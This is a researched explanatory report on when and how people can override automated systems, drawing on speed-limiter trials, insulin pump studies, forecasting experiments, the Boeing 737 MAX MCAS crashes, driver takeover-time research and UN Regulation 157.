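An experimenter can find out what would have happened without an override by setting a task with a known answer, planting a fault, or giving the override to a random half of the users. Outside an experiment, someone has to reconstruct the case from logs. The outcome alone can mislead, because a driver who overrides a speed limiter to speed past a school has made a bad decision even if they hit nobody.

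### Speed limiters on the road

British field trials held between 2004 and 2006 provide some of the most detailed evidence on drivers who could override a speed limiter. Lai and Carsten's *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver* (2012) discusses these trials. The full project report, Lai, Chorlton and Carsten's *Overall Field Trial Results* (2007), covers 79 drivers around Leeds and in Leicestershire who each used a modified Skoda for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four, and off again for the last. When it was on, drivers could override it by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. It took over again when the car dropped below the speed limit or the driver pressed a green button.

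The table shows the share of distance driven with the limiter overridden, and the 85th-percentile speed, which the fastest 15% of driving exceeded.

| Speed limit | Distance overridden | 85th percentile before | With limiter | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 13.3% | 25.1 mph | 23.4 mph | 25.2 mph |
| 30 mph | 8.1% | 34.7 mph | 32.2 mph | 34.8 mph |
| 40 mph | 7.7% | 43.4 mph | 41.4 mph | 43.5 mph |
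| 50 mph | 7.0% | 52.8 mph | 51.0 mph | 53.0 mph |
| 60 mph | 1.3% | 56.3 mph | 55.7 mph | 56.0 mph |
| 70 mph | 16.3% | 78.0 mph | 73.7 mph | 76.9 mph |

The speeds include stretches where drivers overrode the limiter, so it lowered speeds even though they could switch it off at will. The drop was statistically significant on every type of road except those with a 60 mph limit, and it largely disappeared once the limiter was off again. The figures for 20 mph roads are the least reliable, because those roads made up less than 1% of the distance driven and only about half the drivers used them.

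The 60 mph row also shows how a raw override rate can mislead. Drivers overrode the limiter on only 1.3% of the distance they drove under that limit because it seldom restricted them. Most British roads with a 60 mph limit are winding single carriageways, where drivers had hardly exceeded 60 before the trial. The low rate is therefore not evidence that they accepted the limiter. A fair rate would count only the driving in which the limiter held the car back.

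Lai and colleagues found that the drivers who most needed the limiter generally used it least, and Lai and Carsten reach the same conclusion. Younger drivers overrode it more than older ones, men more than women, and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed more than people who hadn't. But on 30 mph roads, drivers who intended to speed behaved much like the rest, and the difference appeared on 70 mph roads. Drivers from workplace fleets overrode the limiter less than private motorists in town and more on fast roads.

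None of this shows how many overrides were justified. The cars recorded speed and position ten times a second but carried no video, and a log entry looks the same whether the driver was passing a tractor or was late for work. Drivers said they felt less safe with the limiter when overtaking or in fast traffic, so some overrides probably had a good reason. *Could Intelligent Speed Adaptation make overtaking unsafe?* (Jamson, Chorlton and Carsten, 2012), a driving-simulator study, found that drivers became less inclined to start overtaking when they couldn't override the limiter. But after months with the limiter, the Skoda drivers were less likely to believe that speeding would get them there sooner, so by their own account the benefit of a routine override was small.

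Overriding also became more common as drivers covered more distance, and Lai and colleagues found no fixed point at which it levelled off. A trial of a few weeks could therefore underestimate how often drivers would eventually override. The drivers were volunteers, and the researchers turned away anyone with a drink-driving conviction or more than two accidents in three years, so the sample probably left out the people most likely to abuse an override.

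New York's later fleet trial was much larger, and drivers could override the limiter for only 15 seconds at a time. In *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) compared 270 city vehicles and school buses with 270 similar vehicles without a limiter. For most of the driving, the limiter activated only at 11 mph over the posted limit. To exclude time in traffic jams, they counted only driving at 5 mph below the limit or faster, about a fifth of all driving time.

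The share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17% in the 60 days before activation to 1.14% in the 60 days after, a drop of 64%. In the comparison vehicles, it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. Driving at up to 11 mph over the limit did not change, as expected, because the device did not respond to it.

Here, unlike in Britain, the worst drivers seemed to benefit most, though the evidence for this is weak. In the half of the equipped vehicles with the worst earlier record, 109 of 115 improved, against 89 of 116 in the better half. But vehicles chosen for an unusually bad two months tend to do better in the next two anyway, and a vehicle that rarely speeds has little room to improve. The same caution applies to a separate group of 130 vehicles chosen for a history of speeding. Their severe speeding fell by 49%, but the evaluation followed them for only 30 days on each side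 of the change and did not compare them with a similar group.

A 15-second override gives habitual speeders much less opportunity to speed than the British button did, which may help explain the different results. But the New York drivers were also at work, their employer could see their speed, and their limiter let them exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph. Neither trial can isolate the override's effect, because neither compared drivers who had an override with drivers who had the same limiter without one.

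Drivers have the clearest reason to override a speed assist system when it shows the wrong limit, and this happens often enough to matter. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety body. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the systems misread up to one in four changes of speed limit. They could still meet the EU standard, which Auto Express describes as showing the correct limit over at least 90% of the test distance, because most of a drive takes place between signs. A fleet manager who wants to know how many overrides were justified could first compare the limit the car displayed with the limit on the sign, then ask drivers about the overrides where the two matched.

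### Automated insulin delivery

An insulin-pump user has more at stake than most drivers and more information to contribute. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they need doses large enough to keep glucose from climbing but not so large that it drops too low. Trials usually report two measures. Time in range is the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and it reflects average glucose over roughly three months.

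Most automated pumps are "hybrid" systems, which adjust insulin in the background but leave mealtime doses to the user. Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, worked like this in its main trial:

1. A sensor under the skin sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes.
2. The algorithm predicts what the glucose level will be in 30 minutes.
3. If the prediction is above 160 mg/dL, the pump increases the background flow of insulin. Below 112.5 it reduces the flow, and below 70 it stops it.
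4. If the prediction is above 180, the pump can also give an extra correction dose, at most once an hour.
5. Before eating, the user enters the grams of carbohydrate in the meal. The pump proposes a dose, and the user accepts or changes it.

For example, a user's calculator is set to one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, and she is about to eat 60 grams, which comes to 6 units. The calculator adds 2 units because her glucose is somewhat high and subtracts 1 for insulin still working from an earlier dose, for a suggested dose of 7. But she is about to go running, which will lower her glucose, so she takes 5. She can also choose a higher target for exercise, suspend insulin delivery, switch the automation off, or change the settings behind the calculation.

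The iLet "bionic pancreas", made by Beta Bionics, takes most of these decisions away from the user. It needs only her body weight to start, and then adapts its doses. At meals she announces breakfast, lunch or dinner and says whether it is about the usual size, smaller or larger. She cannot choose a dose or request a correction dose. She can still take the pump off, and if she wants more insulin she can announce a meal she isn't going to eat.

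Brown, Kovatchev, Raghinaru and colleagues tested Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automation. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group, an adjusted difference of 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. HbA1c ended about 0.33 percentage points lower with Control-IQ.

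*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), by the Bionic Pancreas Research Group, assigned 219 people to the iLet bionic pancreas and 107 to their usual care with a glucose sensor for 13 weeks. HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care, and time in range was again about 11 percentage points higher with the iLet. There were 17.7 severe low-glucose events per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size.

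The two gains of 11 points don't show that the user's dosing decisions add nothing. The iLet participants started with worse control and so had more room to improve, while about a third of people in that trial were already using a hybrid system when they joined. The two pumps also run different algorithms. Each trial compared a complete system with something else, and neither compared one algorithm with and without the user's power to change a dose. The iLet result does show that many people can do well with very little control over their doses, at least for three months.

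*Simplified Meal Announcement Versus Precise Carbohydrate Counting* (Petrovski, Campbell, Pasha and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller trial that comes closer to isolating the user's contribution. It gave 34 adolescents the same automated pump. Half counted the carbohydrate in every meal, and half picked from a few preset amounts. Time in range was 80.3% for those who counted and 73.5% for those who didn't. Since the algorithm was the same, the difference came from the quality of the information users gave it. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants (p = 0.043), and the trial didn't test whether users do better when they reject the machine's answer.

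To judge the overrides, a researcher would have to log each proposed dose, the dose the user took, and her glucose over the next few hours. Even then, comparing changed doses with accepted ones would be misleading. The runner who took 5 units instead of the proposed 7 might end up at 120 mg/dL, the same as after an ordinary dinner for which she accepted the proposed dose. Her override would seem to have made no difference, even though the full 7 units might have sent her glucose dangerously low. Patients also sometimes enter carbohydrates they aren't eating to get more insulin, and the log then records an override as a meal. A trial could avoid both problems by randomly allowing or blocking changes to the proposed dose, within safe limits, though many users would refuse to join.

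### Letting people adjust a forecast

Experimenters can do this randomisation easily when nobody's health depends on the result. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; final version in *Management Science*, 2018), participants predicted real high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned them a bigger bonus. The first two experiments varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

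| What users of the model could change | Chose the model, experiment 1 (288 people) | Chose the model, experiment 2 (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Half of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | | 68% |

Cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people accepted the model. In the second experiment, people also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed, moving them an average of 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2.

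In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than people who could not, because more of them used it. The adjustments themselves did not help, as the third experiment shows most clearly. In that experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. In the first round of ten forecasts, free adjustment produced significantly larger errors than the unaltered model, and limited adjustment produced errors of about the same size.

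In the second round, participants could choose their method. Those who adjusted the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who left the model alone by 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. Because participants picked their own methods, these figures partly reflect the kind of person who chose each method. Together, the experiments suggest that the override made people willing to use a model that predicted better than they did, and that limiting the override kept them from spoiling the result.

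A patient who abandons an automated pump because she can't alter anything gets no benefit from its algorithm, so a small amount of control may be worth a small loss of accuracy. But people accepted the model almost as readily when they had very little power over it. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an override has a real effect, and a company could win trust with a control that barely affects the outcome. Trust did grow among people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round. In the second, 30% of them chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it.

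Gubaydullina, Judek, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) repeated the basic test in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process* and again found that people accepted an algorithm more readily if they could alter its output slightly. Letting people influence the algorithm's input had only a limited effect. The starting assumption that people resist algorithms is less certain, because Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. That preference is compatible with resistance, since Dietvorst and colleagues had earlier reported that most people chose an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. People also want to adjust forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance of another person's forecasts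 from 21% to 41%, and of the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

The forecasters had no information about the students that the model lacked, and they stood to lose at most a few dollars. A pump user about to go running knows about the run before the pump has any data on it, and has much more at stake. Dietvorst and colleagues say that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Their results are a reason to be wary of overrides based on a hunch, but they provide little evidence about overrides based on private knowledge.

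### Failing to override

A log of button presses doesn't record the overrides that users should have made but didn't, so researchers usually measure these by planting a fault. In the best-known example, a 1992 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed this advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional paper checklist.

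A quarter of the pilots with paper checklists shut down the wrong engine without any automated advice, so the false advice accounts for roughly 50 of the 75 percentage points. The study doesn't show that the automated checklist made flying more dangerous overall, because the experimenters made sure it was wrong. Suppose that pilots with paper always err 25% of the time, and that pilots with the automated checklist err 75% of the time when it is wrong and never when it is right. The automated checklist would then lead to fewer wrong shutdowns than paper if it were wrong in less than a third of fires. Those assumptions favor the machine, but they show why a designer needs to know both how often the machine fails and how people respond when it does.

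Following bad advice is an error of commission. People also make errors of omission, failing to act because the machine gave no warning. In an example from Jovchevski and colleagues, a pilot using autopilot doesn't notice the aircraft drifting from its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, though the altimeter shows the drift. Drivers supervising a car that steers itself probably make errors of omission more often than errors of commission, since the car may give no sign that anything is wrong.

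Experience only partly protects people against mistakes when they work with a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions. In a 1998 study of pilots, however, the more experienced made more omission errors. Neither the radiologists nor the pilots, who flew in a simulator, were in danger, so these experiments don't show how much more attentive people are when they are at risk themselves.

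Two competing explanations call for different remedies. One is that people save effort by relying on the machine's signal instead of checking for themselves. The other is that they trust the machine more than it deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues use this distinction to separate weak automation bias, in which the person never looks at the conflicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees it and defers to the machine anyway. Making the conflicting instrument more prominent might help a pilot who never looked at it, but it would do much less for one who looked and still trusted the computer, because that pilot first needs a reason to doubt the computer. The rate of wrong shutdowns alone doesn't distinguish the two biases, so researchers would also have to record where pilots looked or ask them afterwards what they had noticed.

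Over-reliance also depends on how the advice is designed. In research that Jovchevski and colleagues review, people over-relied more on systems that recommended an action than on systems that only helped them analyse the situation, and more when the system didn't show a confidence level for each case. Users are therefore more likely to accept a dose of 7 units without question if the pump shows only that figure than if it also displays the readings behind it and flags a doubtful sensor.

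Jovchevski and colleagues don't count a missed override as bias when an unreasonable workload left the person no real chance to check. Counting those cases as over-reliance would attribute to the user a design fault that more training or better warnings about trust wouldn't fix. Before asking why a user didn't override the machine, an investigator has to establish how many seconds the user had.

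## Making sure the user can override in time

Those seconds have to cover four steps. The user must notice that something is wrong, understand what the machine is doing, choose a response and carry it out. If the steps take N, U, C and A seconds, the user can override in time only if

N + U + C + A < H,

where H is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when harm becomes unavoidable. That moment comes before the harm itself. A car at 71 mph, the speed in the Mountain View crash, needs about 63 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who can only brake has therefore run out of time when the barrier is still two seconds away.

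A user who can't move a control, or doesn't know what it does, will fail to override the machine however much time she has. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 involved problems of time, knowledge and strength, and the flight recorders recorded the time of most events to the second.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the wing already meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser sets the aircraft's trim, meaning the attitude it settles into when nobody pushes or pulls the control column. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of safety recommendations from September 2019, describes how the original version behaved:

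1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. There was one vane on each side, but MCAS acted on a high reading from either one alone.
2. If the reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches, which sit under the thumb on each control wheel.
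4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go of the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

When a sensor was broken, its reading stayed high and the cycle kept repeating. The thumb switches met most of the conditions for a real override because pilots used them every day and they worked immediately, but the machine undid the correction five seconds later.

Two cut-out switches between the pilots provided a stronger override. They disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, which stopped MCAS for as long as the switches stayed off. But the thumb switches used the same motor, so cutting the power also removed the quickest way to reverse what MCAS had already done. Only a hand-operated wheel remained, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. The safest order was to trim the nose back up with the thumb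 switches first and then cut the power.

A pilot's reflexes were also less useful than on older 737s, where pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing removed that protection for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back.

### Lion Air flight 610

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21° higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted and ran for most of the flight. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives a timeline of what followed.

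MCAS first trimmed the nose down about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps had fully retracted, and continued for about ten seconds. The captain began trimming the nose back up 11 seconds after MCAS started. The crew then extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS from activating, though nobody had told them that the system existed. It resumed when they retracted the flaps a second time. The timeline lists 26 activations in the remaining six and a half minutes.

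The captain countered the first 21 of them, usually starting to trim back within three to six seconds. He mostly returned the stabiliser to between 5 and 6 units, where a lower number means more nose-down trim. Then he asked the first officer to take over.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS trims nose down for | Stabiliser afterwards | First officer trims nose up for | Stabiliser afterwards |
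|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | 3.5 |
| 39 | 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s in two bursts | 3.4 |
| 27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 1.3 |
| 11 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | Not given |
| 1 | Until the end | Not given | None | Not given |

MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds in all, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. His pull on the column rose from 65 to 93 pounds as the nose dropped. He used the correct switch, but in bursts that were too short. The captain had held it for about six seconds after most MCAS activations, but the timeline doesn't record him telling the first officer that this was necessary. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches.

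### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Before the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines about the problem and told pilots to use the cut-out switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches, but the aircraft still crashed.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reconstructs the flight. Shortly after lift-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor jumped to 74.5° while the right one never read more than 15.3°. The autopilot was on for about half a minute and moved the stabiliser from its take-off setting of 5.6 units to 4.6. When the flaps came up, MCAS activated for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser to 2.1. The captain, already pulling with about 90 pounds of force, trimmed back for only two seconds. MCAS activated again, and this time he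 trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled the second activation but not the first. The first officer suggested the cut-out switches, the captain agreed, and they cut power to the stabiliser trim about 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser.

A third MCAS command then had no effect, so the switches worked. But the stabiliser was at 2.3 units and the aircraft was flying at 332 knots. The two pilots had to hold the nose up by pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds for the next two and a half minutes. When the first officer tried the hand wheel, he reported within about ten seconds that it wasn't working.

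The wheel was intact. It tilts the stabiliser by turning a long screw, and air pressure on the tail resists the movement. When the pilots pulled back on the column, they raised the elevators (the hinged panels at the rear of the stabiliser), and the load from the elevators opposed the nose-up movement they needed. Such loads grow with the square of airspeed, so they are about 85% greater at 340 knots than at 250. Pilots of early 737s learned to reduce the load by briefly letting go of the column, and to turn the wheel while the load was lower. An aircraft loses height during this manoeuvre, and this one was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield.

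The captain, his voice audibly strained, said "Put them up", and the recorder picked up a click like that of the switches going back on. The inquiry, quoted by FlightGlobal, said the crew were probably looking for another way to relieve a force it called "unbearable". Restoring the power made their thumb switches work again, but they used them only for two brief inputs. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the recording ended within another 23 seconds.

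The cut-out switches therefore worked as an override only if the crew used them before the aircraft was badly out of trim, or trimmed it back first. Otherwise, the switches stopped the machine but left the aircraft out of trim. Designers of other systems can make the same mistake by giving users a stop button that also disables the means of undoing what the machine has done.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

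A manufacturer has to estimate how dangerous each possible failure is, and the estimate depends on how the pilots will respond. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, Boeing relied on assumptions that FAA guidance allowed and that it used for all its models.

| Boeing assumed that | On the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement | The Lion Air first officer spent the last minutes on a checklist for unreliable airspeed |
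| Pilots would act immediately to trim away the extra force | The captains began to trim after 11 seconds (Lion Air) and 14 seconds (Ethiopian) |
| Countering the failure would not take exceptional strength | The Ethiopian crew pulled with an average of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes |
| Pilots would follow a memorised procedure that dealt with the failure | The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches but could not turn the wheel |

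The 11 and 14 seconds run from the start of each first activation to the first nose-up trim input. The pilots probably pulled on the column sooner, but only trimming removes the force.

Boeing followed FAA guidance under which pilots respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives four seconds, probably because it adds a second for noticing the fault. It also reports that in a 2012 simulator session one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. One pilot's session is weak evidence of how often pilots would be that slow, but a test pilot in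 a simulator expects trouble and so is unlikely to be among the slowest to respond.

A few extra seconds leave the pilot with much more to correct. When MCAS first activated on Lion Air 610, it moved the stabiliser 2.3 units in about ten seconds. At that rate, a pilot who trims back after four seconds has about 0.9 units to undo, while one who takes ten has to undo all 2.3, with the nose lower and the aircraft going faster.

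When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it created the fault by moving the stabiliser directly. A real sensor fault also activated the captain's stick shaker and made his airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off, and that aircraft show pilots which action comes first.

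Some of the alerts were also misleading. A stick shaker warns the pilot that the aircraft is close to a stall, and pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which MCAS was already doing. On the Ethiopian flight, the shaker warned that the aircraft was too slow while another alarm warned for more than two minutes that it was too fast. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped, but it did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft.

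### Criticism of the crews and the maintenance

Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, not the software alone (Euronews, 2019). The details in the KNKT report reflect badly on the airline.

Pilots had reported airspeed and altitude faults on the aircraft for several days before the crash. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor with a second-hand one, which an American repair shop had set up incorrectly. The installation test should have exposed an error of 21°, but the engineer recorded no readings from it. He gave investigators photographs as evidence, but one showed the captain's display before the replacement sensor had arrived, and those of the test came from another aircraft.

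That evening a different crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta and had the same malfunction. The captain compared the instruments, worked out that his were wrong and handed control to his first officer. After three automatic nose-down movements, he used the cut-out switches. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. While the captain was reaching for a handbook, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit had warned him that the aircraft was diving. In the technical log, the captain mentioned the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light. He did not mention the cut-out switches or the stick shaker, which had run for 96 minutes. Engineers in Jakarta cleaned some parts, ran tests and released the aircraft for its last flight.

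His success shows that a crew could handle the fault, but not that it could do so as fast as Boeing assumed. He cut the power more than two minutes after radioing that he had an instrument failure.

The accident crew did less well. The first officer took more than a minute to find the unreliable-airspeed checklist, and told the captain during the search that there wasn't one. For years, instructors had noted weaknesses in the first officer's situational awareness and manual flying. They had also told the captain to improve his teamwork. KNKT counted the crew's flying, use of checklists and communication among the contributing factors.

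French and American investigators thought the Ethiopian report was too easy on the crew. BEA (2023), the French accident investigation bureau, accepted the conclusions about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of what the pilots did before it activated. The NTSB objected that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the crash, and said that a bird strike had most likely broken the sensor. The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience. The engines also stayed close to take-off power for most of the flight, and the wheel became harder to turn as the aircraft gained speed. The pilots could have reduced power by hand but did not. However, EAIB found that the faulty sensor had also stopped the automatic throttle from receiving valid commands, which gave the crew a second task with no explicit alert.

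Even if all of this criticism is fair, the design is still flawed. Airlines will always employ some inexperienced pilots and some who struggle with checklists, and an override has to work for them too. Boeing in effect accepted this when it redesigned MCAS. The new version acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once per event, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the column. These changes give pilots more time to override MCAS, but mostly they reduce the need to.

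Of the 346 people who died on the two aircraft, 342 were not pilots and could not override the machine. The passengers' main protection was the pilots' own stake in surviving, and it wasn't enough. The 182 passengers on the flight from Denpasar also had no say when the captain decided to continue to Jakarta with the stick shaker running.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Some automated cars let the driver stop watching the road. When the car can't handle a situation alone, it issues a takeover request. The driver is then in a much worse position to take over than an airline pilot. She may be reading with her hands off the wheel, she has had no simulator training, and at motorway speed she has only seconds to respond, while the Ethiopian crew had minutes.

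*Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Drivers' average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from about 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they had been looking at something else, especially if they were holding a phone or tablet. Response times also varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages, so in those conditions the slowest drivers are likely to take even longer than the average alone would suggest.

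The 2.7 seconds partly reflects how the experimenters set up the task. A driver who sees a stationary car ahead will grab the wheel, while one who sees no danger may finish what she is doing first. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when nothing was wrong. The typical driver took about 4.6 seconds when she had been watching the road and about 6.1 when she had been reading a magazine, and times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest drivers may have been able to respond faster, since nothing in the experiment required them to. But a takeover request on a real road may also come before the driver can see any reason for it.

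A short takeover time isn't necessarily a good sign either. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally made worse decisions, for example by checking their mirrors less. They acted sooner because they spent less time understanding the situation (U in the inequality), and that time was too short.

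Most studies measure takeover time only until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, although she may need much longer to drive well. In a simulator study for German insurers, *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving*, Vogelpohl, Vollrath and colleagues (2016) found that it took seven to eight seconds for 90% of heavily distracted drivers to switch the automation off, and 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to look at the mirror and the speedometer. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

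A driver may not act even when she is looking at the danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, after which it failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one (28%) hit the object, although they had their eyes on the road and many had their hands on the wheel. They had seen it but expected the car to deal with it. Monitoring a driver's gaze can therefore show that she is able to notice a danger without showing that she understands she must act.

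### The rules in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways without the user's supervision. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation doesn't cover a car like the one in the Mountain View crash, because that driver was supposed to supervise at all times.

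The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. It sets these times:

- The car must keep driving while it waits for the user. If she hasn't responded, it may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. A severe failure allows it to begin immediately.
- Within 4 seconds, the demand must become more insistent and include something the user can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a tug on the seat belt.
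- Before an event it can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to come to a stop first if nobody responds.
- The car must keep checking that the user is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. If it finds no adequate sign for 30 seconds, it must warn her, and if that has no effect within another 15 seconds, it must demand that she take over.

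The last rule is meant to shorten N. If the user has fallen asleep, they get a warning before there is anything to respond to.

Other rules determine what counts as an override. Steering must override the system when it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which the manufacturer sets so that a knee against the wheel doesn't switch off the automated steering. Braking harder than the system does must also override it. To end the automation during a transition demand, the user has to take hold of the wheel, and the system has to confirm that she is paying attention. This prevents a half-awake user from taking control, but it could also delay an alert user if a sensor wrongly detects that she isn't paying attention. The car may also weaken or block an input that it detects is about to cause a collision, so the user's override is strong but not absolute. The car must also have a data recorder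 that logs when control passes between the user and the system.

The same UN forum aimed to adopt a global regulation on all automated driving systems in June 2026. Its drafts rely less on fixed numbers of seconds and more on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe. A manufacturer whose car relies on takeovers would therefore have to show that its users can manage them.

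### A ten-second warning at 130 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h and alerts its user to take over when it is 10 seconds from an obstacle in its lane. The car holds its speed until she takes over, and she can't change lanes. It covers 36.1 metres a second, so the warning starts 361 metres from the obstacle. The table shows how hard she has to brake, depending on when she starts.

| Braking starts after | Distance already covered | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time |
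|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (average in Zhang and colleagues) | 98 m | 264 m | 2.5 m/s², gentle to moderate |
| 4.6 s (Eriksson and Stanton, watching the road) | 166 m | 195 m | 3.3 m/s², firm |
| 6.1 s (Eriksson and Stanton, reading) | 220 m | 141 m | 4.6 m/s², hard |
| 8 s | 289 m | 72 m | 9.0 m/s², near the limit on a dry road |
| 10 s | 361 m | None | Impossible |

A car that can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road needs 81 metres to stop from this speed, which leaves the user 7.7 seconds to start braking. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 130 metres, which leaves her 6.4 seconds. The typical magazine reader, who takes 6.1 seconds, would barely avoid the obstacle on the wet road, and many of the slower half would hit it. If the heavily distracted drivers in the German study responded the same way here, roughly one in ten would be at or past the deadline even on a dry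 road.

Regulation 157 allows for slow users by not relying on them alone. An approved car must brake by itself if a collision is imminent. If nobody responds to its request to take over, it can start slowing down after 10 seconds, normally at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car would have to issue its request at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway to stop in time. A user who took 25.7 seconds to respond would find the car already stopped.

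Stopping protects her from what lies ahead, but a stationary car on a fast road may endanger people in cars behind, who had no control over the takeover. The amended regulation allows the car to change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a safer place, if it is able to and there is room.

### Testing whether users have enough time

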